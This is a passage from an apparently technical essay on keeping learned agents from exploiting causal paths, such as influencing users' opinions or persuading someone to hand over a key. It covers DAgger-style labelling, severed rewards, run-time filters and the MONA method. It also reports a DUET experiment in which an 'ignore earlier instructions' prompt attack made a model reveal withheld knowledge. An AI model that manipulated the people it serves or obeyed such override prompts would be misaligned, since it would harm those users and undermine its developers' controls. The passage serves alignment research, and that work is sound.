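The easiest remedy for a substitute rule is to have the planner label more situations. DAgger does this for states the student reaches and requires one planning run per state, but it can't add features, such as a bell, that the training world lacks. The developer has to construct those cases, ideally ones where the likely substitute rules give different results. The labels also pass on the planner's mistakes, and a planner can't give a useful label for an agent that its model doesn't represent.

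Varying the strength of the severed path makes those labels more effective. The severing planner makes the same choice however reliable the path is, so any student that reacts to reliability will disagree with some labels. For instance, a student that rings a working bell 99 percent of the time gives the planner's choice a probability of at most 1 percent, which adds at least 4.6 to the logarithmic loss on each such record. CoinRun offers an indirect precedent, since Ward and colleagues note that an agent trained with the coin in many places did learn to go for the coin.

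This remedy needs a simulator that can vary the path's strength realistically, which is much harder for political opinions than for a bell. The baseline must also stay fixed while the strength varies, or the planner's correct choice may change. Without levers or something similar in the training data, the student may learn to ignore notices altogether. Even well-chosen training examples with bells or whistles won't teach the student about a person who can be persuaded to hand over a drawbridge key.

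Once a student has learned the cut, the developer can protect it by applying the same cut to every later reward and every score used to choose between versions. A single uncut value function or product trial can reintroduce the causal path. The extra computation was small in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation. In real systems, the larger drawback is that the company can't use total clicks to tune the model or choose which version to release.

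Severed rewards are also better at preventing a habit than removing it. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with their method gains nothing from opaque multi-step strategies, and that such strategies will probably have added disadvantages. Those disadvantages push training away from them, but may do so too weakly to remove an existing habit quickly, as in the barging world.

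Keeping the planner in charge at run time avoids the problem of distillation but gives up the speed of a learned policy. A compromise is to let the student propose an action and have a filter check it in the cut model. The filter could block any action whose severed score falls too far below the best available score. In the barging world, ringing scores 0.9 and the long way scores 1. To block ringing, the tolerance must be less than 0.1, and the model's error in comparing the two scores must also be less than 0.1.

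Preserving the cut with a filter may be difficult in practice. The glucose filter built by Kwon and colleagues makes risky actions less likely but does not rule them out. It also lets the trained policy act without the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small prediction errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. A severance filter would involve the same tradeoff between overreacting to noise and letting small violations through. It would still permit any harmful side effect that the planner does not account for.

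For a language model, a developer could try to restate the cut in a prompt at run time, such as by telling the model to disregard its influence on the user's opinions. *DUET* (2026) suggests that users could easily undo this, and that distillation might help. Its teacher was a model prompted to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. When a user's prompt told the teacher to ignore earlier instructions, its score on questions about the withheld material rose from 4.52 to 37.62. The score of a student trained to imitate it rose only from 5.98 to 7.27. This is encouraging for a cut that has to withstand users, but the attack changed only the prompt, with no further training.

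Running the severing planner itself depends less on what the student has learned than the other remedies do, so it makes the most sense where mistakes are serious and there is time to plan. Where there isn't time, the developer should combine constructed cases with severed rewards and selection. The constructed cases can correct a bad rule that severed rewards would barely change, and severed rewards and selection keep later training from undoing the correction.
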